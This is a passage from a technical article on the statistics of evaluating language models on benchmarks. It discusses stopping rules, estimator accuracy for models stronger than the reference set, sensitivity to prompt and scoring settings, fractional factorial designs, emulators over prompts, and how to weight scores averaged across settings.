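1. Over the last 30 questions, the highest and lowest estimates differ by no more than a first threshold.
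2. The 95% credible interval is no wider than a second threshold.

In the tests, the first threshold was 0.5 points and the second ranged from 0.5 to 3 points. The second usually determined the stopping point. These targets are strict for a small question bank. If the bank has 1,000 questions and the model scores 70%, a simple random sample needs about 780 questions to give an interval 3 points wide, and about 990 to give one 0.5 points wide.

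Stopping when an interval looks narrow can reduce its coverage, because the evaluator may stop when the uncertainty happens to look small. BayesAME is partly protected because, as in ProEval, the scores don't affect the interval's width directly. They affect it only when the program re-estimates α and β.

A stopping rule also has to match its target. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AI Security Institute tool for evaluations that run each question several times. It stops when a credible interval is narrow enough or, failing that, has almost stopped shrinking. In nine tests with about 200 questions and ten runs of each, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed the average score by a mean of 0.6 points.

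But optstop's interval for right-or-wrong scores describes the population score, so it doesn't shrink to zero once every question in the bank has been run. For a deterministic model that scores 50% on 200 questions, the 97% interval would be about 15 points wide. Repeated runs could not narrow it to the 5-point threshold in Pilditch's tests, so only the fallback rule could end the evaluation early.

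### How accurate the estimates are

Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested BayesAME on recorded results from seven benchmarks, with 44 to 448 models per benchmark. They estimated the scores of ten models at a time and used 10%, 50% or 90% of the remaining pool as reference models. In one version, they picked the ten models at random. In the other, they took the ten best, discarded the next 20% and drew the reference models from the rest.

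The table shows the errors for the six right-or-wrong benchmarks, with half the pool as reference models. Errors are scaled so that a plain random sample's error is always 100. "Corrected regression" is a Bayesian version of the method from Zhang and colleagues that corrects its predictions with a random sample.

| Benchmark | BayesAME, new models picked at random | BayesAME, stronger new models | Corrected regression, stronger new models | ProEval, stronger new models |
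| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 80 | 84 | 90 | 512 |
| MMLU-Pro (business and law) | 75 | 83 | 84 | 1,563 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (five tasks) | 63 | 73 | 79 | 1,143 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65 | 69 | 71 | 684 |
| MuSR | 69 | 76 | 80 | 496 |
| IFEval | 68 | 90 | 94 | 1,576 |

On average, BayesAME's error was 30% lower than a random sample's for typical new models and 21% lower for stronger ones. If its error were 30% lower at every sample size and its interval had the correct width, the earlier example would need about 640 questions instead of 780. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also found that BayesAME gave the best trade-off between error and number of questions when the stopping rule was active.

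These figures mostly describe long runs. They combine the errors at all sample sizes, from one question to the full bank, and multiply each error by the number of questions run. For a plain random sample, half the total comes from runs that cover more than half the bank, and less than 2% from runs that cover under 5%. The emphasis on long runs especially penalizes ProEval, which its developers tested with 1% of the bank and whose estimate needn't converge to the bank score. The table therefore doesn't establish that ProEval would be 16 times worse than random sampling after 15 questions.

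Scoring each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option, instead of as right or wrong, reduced the errors further. For new models picked at random, BayesAME's error fell by 50% on GPQA and 57% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the drop came from probabilities varying less than zeros and ones, which also reduced the error of a plain random sample, by 41% and 31%. Probabilities also make shared patterns rarer, so BayesAME can choose its questions more often.

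However, the average probability can differ from the accuracy at temperature zero, as it does in one of Miller's examples. An evaluator who wants the accuracy of a deterministic run therefore can't report the average probability instead, even though it is more precise.

Adding embeddings of the questions' wording to BayesAME didn't tangibly improve it, and a prior that kept abilities between 0 and 1 did worse than the normal prior. Evaluating several new models together reduced the number of questions needed when the models behaved alike, but slightly increased the errors when they didn't.

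Cordero Encinar and colleagues report errors and how well the estimates rank the models, but they did not measure the coverage of the credible intervals. This omission matters more than it does for ProEval, because BayesAME's stopping rule relies on the interval. They themselves note that a reliable stopping rule needs intervals that reflect the true remaining uncertainty. They repeated each evaluation 200 times with known bank scores, so they could have counted how often the interval at the stopping point contained the bank score.

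### Models stronger than their references

The tests on stronger models address a finding by Zhang and colleagues that the average of a random subset is hard to beat when a new model outperforms all the reference models. Their 2025 study used at least 83 models for each benchmark and repeated every test 100 times. With 50 questions per model, only the corrected regression had a smaller average error than a random sample for the stronger models. Of the other nine methods, the closest combines clustering with a statistical model of question difficulty. Its error was 4.7 points, compared with 4.6 for a random sample, and most of the others had much larger errors.

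A simplified example explains much of the failure. Suppose the reference models' bank scores have a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 8 points, and a score on 50 random questions has a sampling error of about 7 points. To predict the bank score of a similar model, a regression should count only 8²/(8² + 7²) = 57% of the gap between the model's 50-question score and 45%, because the rest is probably luck. If a new model scores 80% on both the 50 questions and the whole bank, the same rule predicts 45 + 0.57 × 35 = 65%, which is 15 points too low.

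The corrected regression uses the new model's answers to estimate how its score on a question depends on the reference models' scores on that question. It then predicts the new model's scores on the remaining questions and corrects for the average error on the random sample. If the reference results are uninformative, the estimate is roughly the plain average.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern on seven benchmarks with 30 reference models and 10% of each bank. Their own method chooses informative questions and fits a regression to them. The average errors, in points, were:

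| Method | Similar reference models | Reference models from the bottom half, new models from the top 30% | New model from a family with no reference models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Corrected regression | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Chosen questions and regression | 1.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The last column, which leaves out one benchmark, shows the test in which the reference set had no models from one family, such as Qwen or Llama. The error hardly changed, so the trouble seems to come from scores outside the reference range, not simply from a new developer or design. Even the corrected regression beat random sampling by so little that the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlapped.

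Zhang and colleagues overstate the advantage of random sampling when they write that it beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, even when the reference models resemble the new ones. In their averages for that setting, 100 random questions gave an error of 3.3 points, while a regression with 50 gave 2.9 and the best method with 50 gave 2.7. The claim holds for the stronger models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points and no method with 50 did better than 4.0.

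Cordero Encinar and colleagues say their results overturn the skepticism about choosing questions and about beating the average from a random sample. They have a good case on the second point, since BayesAME beat the random average for stronger models on all the benchmarks. But so did the corrected regression that Zhang and colleagues had already recommended, and BayesAME's error was only 1% to 7% lower than the regression's on the right-or-wrong benchmarks. The other methods that predict from reference results, including ProEval, did worse than a random sample on every benchmark when the new models were stronger, as the 2025 study would suggest.

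The evidence for choosing questions is weaker. With right-or-wrong scores and stronger new models, BayesAME fell back on random selection for four of the six benchmarks. On the other two, choosing questions reduced the error by 5% and 9% compared with a version of BayesAME that picks them at random. With continuous scores, the reduction ranged from 0% to 27%. Choosing questions can help, but mainly when the evaluator has continuous scores and enough varied reference models.

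The two studies also cover different budgets. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 to 200 questions, a range that contributes little to BayesAME's summary figures for large banks. For stronger models, the corrected regression's advantage over random sampling fell from 13% with 50 questions to 2% with 200, so Zhang and colleagues would expect past results to help little at larger budgets. BayesAME's results suggest that past results can still help there, at least with its larger sets of reference models. Ling and colleagues add that random subsets often do well on average but are unstable from one draw to the next, which matters to an evaluator who draws only once.

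Selecting questions at random, with a correction from past results, is safer for a model that may be stronger than all its references. BayesAME often does this anyway, but its stopping rule depends on an interval whose coverage nobody has measured. Hsu and Shekhar's betting intervals keep their coverage no matter when the evaluator stops, though they may need more questions to become as narrow.

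## Evaluation settings as the inputs of a computer experiment

The estimates so far have been of a model's score under one fixed set of evaluation settings. But an evaluator must decide how to word the prompt, how to label and order the answer options, how many worked examples to include, and how to turn the model's output into a score. Let s be one complete set of these choices. The model's score on question q is then f(q, s), and each s has its own bank score, B(s).

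Settings resemble simulator inputs more closely than questions do. The evaluator chooses them, as an engineer chooses a temperature, so they need not be treated as a sample from a population. If the runs are deterministic, the same settings always give the same B(s). If each setting has only a few possible values, the evaluator can list every combination. The main difference from simulator inputs is that many settings have no numerical scale. The number of examples has one, but there is no midpoint between labeling the options with letters and labeling them with digits.

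### Twenty-six ways to ask the same questions

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) measured how much settings matter on multiple-choice tests. (A harness is the software that puts questions to a model and scores the answers.) The study used 12 downloadable models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 3,679 questions: 1,000 each from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and 679 from TruthfulQA.

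Every model answered every question under 26 settings. In 24 of them, the model wrote its answer, and these settings covered every combination of four prompt formats and six orders of the options. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the program picks the option with the highest average log-probability per token as a continuation of the prompt. Written answers used greedy decoding, and likelihood scoring involves no random draws, so in principle the model, the question and the settings determine every result.

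On average, a model answered 85% of the questions correctly under some of the 26 settings and incorrectly under others. It answered about 11% correctly under every setting and 4% incorrectly under every setting. The table shows the four models that came first under at least one setting. The reference setting has plain letter labels, the original option order and a written answer.

| Model | Reference score | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings in which it came first |
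| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 30.6% | 88.6% | 16 |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 52.0% | 83.2% | 1 |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% | 8 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% | 1 |

Changing the labels from letters to digits moved first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b in all six option orders, and qwen3-14b won by at least 91 questions each time. llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b each came first once, both under likelihood scoring, but they won by only one and three questions, which is close to a tie. Even a near tie for first is a large change for mixtral-8x7b, which ranked 11th of 12 under the reference setting. On average, changing from the reference to another setting reversed the order of about 29% of the 66 pairs of models.

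Parupudi also argues that the questions models answer consistently don't support the order of neighboring models. On questions where each model's result was the same under all 26 settings, neighbors were tied or nearly tied. This test is so strict that a question doesn't count as evidence for the better model even if that model passes it under 25 settings and the other never does. None of the 8.2-point gap between mixtral-8x7b and llama3.2-3b comes from consistent questions, yet llama3.2-3b didn't outscore mixtral-8x7b under any of the 26 settings.

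The study still uses random numbers in seven steps:

- choosing the questions,
- choosing five shuffled option orders,
- setting a seed for text generation, which has no effect at temperature zero,
- resampling questions for the intervals on gaps between models,
- resampling questions for the interval on a correlation,
- breaking ties when selecting the 100 questions that best separate strong models from weak ones,
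- drawing random sets of 100 questions for comparison.

The random choices determine which questions and orders to run and how to analyze the results, but not whether a given answer is right. Parupudi confirmed that rerunning the analysis on saved results gives identical output. That check did not rerun the models, so batch effects could still have changed some nearly tied answers.

The 100 questions that best separated the models were also less stable than average, changing outcome for 96% of the models. This matters for methods that choose questions using reference models, because past results from different settings may predict the new model's answers poorly.

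### Settings that fail to read the answer

A low score can mean that the scoring program misread the model's answers. Parupudi allowed at most eight tokens per written answer and counted an answer as wrong if the program found no valid label in it. With letter labels, the program capitalized the output and looked for a single letter from A to D, so the word "a" could count as answer A. The analysis doesn't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, although the released data would allow it.

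Other studies suggest that such failures can produce most of the range. Verma scored one model on the same MMLU questions using four methods. Three methods gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%, and the fourth gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The fourth method compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the reply, but the prompt format didn't reliably put the answer there.

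*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that average MMLU accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the token limit cut off many of its replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

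*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) concludes that much of the sensitivity to prompts in earlier work came from rigid rules for extracting answers. Scores varied less between prompts when a language model judged the answers or when the extraction rules were well designed. But better scoring doesn't remove this sensitivity entirely. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning could substantially affect both scores and rankings, including those of leading commercial models.

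The range from 31% to 89% for gemma4-31b is therefore good evidence that the choice of settings can ruin an evaluation, but much weaker evidence that the model's ability to answer the questions varies that much.

The study also can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of the prompt. The average model got 75% of the questions right under the reference setting, 60% under all six option orders, 40% under all four formats, and 31% under the reference and both likelihood settings. Parupudi concludes that the scoring rule matters most, but the likelihood prompts also left out the list of options, so the model had to continue a question without seeing the alternatives.

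### Four runs instead of eight

Experimental design has a standard way to work out which effects a set of runs can separate. Suppose an evaluator has three settings with two values each: letter or digit labels, original or reversed option order, and no examples or five examples. There are 2³ = 8 combinations. In this made-up case, a deterministic model has the following bank scores:

| Labels | Order | Examples | Bank score | In the half fraction? |
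| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | Original | None | 74% | No |
| Digits | Original | None | 64% | Yes |
| Letters | Reversed | None | 72% | Yes |
| Digits | Reversed | None | 62% | No |
| Letters | Original | Five | 74% | Yes |
| Digits | Original | Five | 72% | No |
| Letters | Reversed | Five | 72% | No |
| Digits | Reversed | Five | 70% | Yes |

When a setting has two values, its main effect is the average score with the first value minus the average score with the second. Over all eight runs, digits lower the score by 6 points, reversing the order lowers it by 2, and examples raise it by 4. There is also an interaction, because examples raise the score by 8 points with digits and by 0 with letters. The size of this interaction is half the difference between those two effects, or 4 points.

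A half fraction uses four of the eight runs. To choose them, code each setting's values as −1 and +1, with digits, reversed order and five examples as +1, and keep the combinations whose three codes multiply to +1. Each value then appears in two runs, and each pair of values from two different settings appears once. The four runs give these estimates:

- digits: (64 + 70)/2 − (72 + 74)/2 = −6 points,
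- reversed order: (72 + 70)/2 − (64 + 74)/2 = +2 points,
- examples: (74 + 70)/2 − (64 + 72)/2 = +4 points.

The estimates for digits and examples are right, but reversing the order appears to help when it hurts. In these four runs, the code for order always equals the code for labels times the code for examples. The estimated order effect is therefore the true order effect plus the interaction between labels and examples, −2 + 4 = +2. Statisticians call effects aliased when a design combines them in one estimate like this. The digit effect is aliased with the interaction between order and examples, and the effect of examples is aliased with the interaction between labels and order. Those two estimates are right only because both interactions are zero here.

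The model is deterministic and the scores already cover the whole bank, so repeating the four runs or running more questions would not help. Only the other four combinations can separate the effects. In those runs, reversing the order changes the score by −6 points, which is the order effect minus the interaction. The average of +2 and −6 is the true order effect of −2, and half their difference is the interaction of 4.

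Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, used a larger design of this kind to test 15 instructions that people add to prompts, such as "think step by step", on Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained exactly three of them, which gives 455 possible prompts. The design used 21 prompts, each run at temperature zero on the same 200 GSM8K questions. This required 4,200 answers, whereas running all 455 prompts would have required 91,000.

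Results from all three main designs showed that instructions to set up equations and to organize the information in a table each lowered accuracy. The harm carried over to new questions. For eight of the nine designs compared, combining the three instructions that looked worst lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points. Combining the three that looked best raised it by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so there was no clear improvement. Choosing 21 prompts at random did about as well as using the designs on both tests.

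With 21 runs, the evaluator can estimate the 15 main effects but not the 105 possible interactions between pairs of instructions. Xie and colleagues also used significance tests that treat any variation the main effects don't explain as random noise. Because every run used temperature zero and the same 200 questions, most of that variation probably comes from interactions, so the tests have the same problem as the F-tests engineers applied to deterministic simulators.

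### Emulators over prompts

An emulator could predict the scores of prompts that nobody has run. *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. It turned each prompt into a list of 50 numbers and fitted four emulators to the prompts' average scores on a task of sorting words into alphabetical order. The emulators were a linear regression, a Gaussian process and two kinds of neural network.

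The smallest comparison used 50 prompts, 35 to fit the emulators and 15 to test them. Each of the 35 had five scores, which were noisy because the model's output and the choice of test examples were both random. All four emulators had fairly large errors, and their 90% intervals contained fewer than 90% of the test prompts' average scores. None was clearly better than the others. With up to 500 prompts, all of them improved, and a Bayesian neural network did best.

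Later work mostly uses emulators to search for good prompts. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) predicts the error of untried prompts with a Gaussian process over embeddings, but warns that a standard Gaussian process has limitations on raw high-dimensional embeddings. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) uses ten neural networks and treats the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. As with ProEval's choice of questions, good search results don't show that the emulator's intervals are reliable.

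A test in the 2024 study also suggests that an emulator is more useful when there are many candidate prompts. The test, on detecting credit card fraud, compared the study's emulator-based search with a method that scores each prompt separately and gives more runs to promising or noisy ones. With 20 candidate prompts, the method that scores prompts separately did slightly better at every evaluation budget. With 200 candidates and 250 evaluations, the emulator-based search found prompts with an average F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy) of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the other method.

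For a short list of settings, running every combination is simpler. It needs no kernel and leaves no approximation error for the listed settings. Parupudi's 26 settings required about 96,000 results per model, and the written answers were at most eight tokens long. *HPSS* (2025), a method for tuning the prompts of AI judges, has eight settings with 12,960 combinations, so running them all on 1,000 questions would take almost 13 million answers.

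An emulator is more attractive for a list that long, especially if some settings, such as the number of examples, have a natural scale along which Latin hypercube sampling could spread the runs. An evaluator who wants only the average over the list can instead draw combinations at random, just as one might draw questions from a bank.

### Ranges, intervals and weights

A range over settings, such as 31% to 89%, gives the lowest and highest scores among the settings tried. Unlike a confidence interval, it has no stated coverage probability. Adding settings can only widen the range or leave it unchanged, whereas a larger random sample usually narrows a confidence interval.

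The option orders show the difference, because Parupudi drew five of them at random. With plain letter labels, gemma4-31b scored 87.96% with the original order and 88.20%, 88.04%, 87.31%, 88.34% and 88.56% with the others. Four options have 24 possible orders, so the five are a random sample of the remaining 23. With the finite-population correction, the estimated average over all 24 orders is 88.1%, with a standard error of 0.18 points. Because there are only five draws, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, from 87.6% to 88.6%, if the scores are roughly normal. The same calculation wouldn't be justified for the four prompt formats, because they weren't a random sample.

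Messing treats prompt wordings as draws from a wider set, but treats the temperature and the choice of model as fixed. Leaving out the other parts of that method, suppose every one of N questions runs with every one of V prompts. Let Q be the variance between questions, P the variance between prompts, and I the variance from interactions between questions and prompts. For a deterministic model with N = 1,000, V = 4, Q = 0.16, P = 0.0001 and I = 0.05, the standard errors for four targets are:

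| Target | Variance | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These questions, these prompts | 0 | 0 |
| These questions, a wider set of prompts | P/V + I/(NV) | 0.61 points |
| A wider population of questions, these prompts | Q/N + I/(NV) | 1.31 points |
| Wider sets of both | Q/N + P/V + I/(NV) | 1.41 points |

Adding more questions doesn't reduce the P/V term. Messing saw the effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. AI judges scored the pairs, and Messing measured how often the ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts. This coverage was reasonable with 100 pairs but only 78% with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around the score from that one judge and prompt. An interval that allowed for new judges and prompts had at least 95% coverage, though it was wider than necessary for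 the average over the judges and prompts in the study.

A wider set of prompts needs a rule for which prompts belong in it. Messing requires all the prompts to have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Under that rule, written answers and likelihood scoring are separate designs, and an evaluator would report a score for each.

Anyone who does average over different settings has to choose weights. Take two made-up models tested under 24 settings with written answers and two with likelihood scoring:

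| Model | Average with written answers | Average with likelihood scoring | Equal weight for each setting | Equal weight for each scoring rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75% | 40% | 72.3% | 57.5% |
| B | 66% | 60% | 65.5% | 63.0% |

Model A is ahead by 6.8 points if all 26 settings count equally, but behind by 5.5 points if the two scoring rules count equally. Both averages are exact for a deterministic model that has answered every question, so a confidence interval cannot determine which model is better. Counting the settings equally gives likelihood scoring a weight of 8%, because only 2 of the 26 settings use it. Someone who plans to use a model with one particular prompt should give that prompt all the weight. For a published comparison, the evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the scores, since otherwise they could choose weights that favor a particular model.
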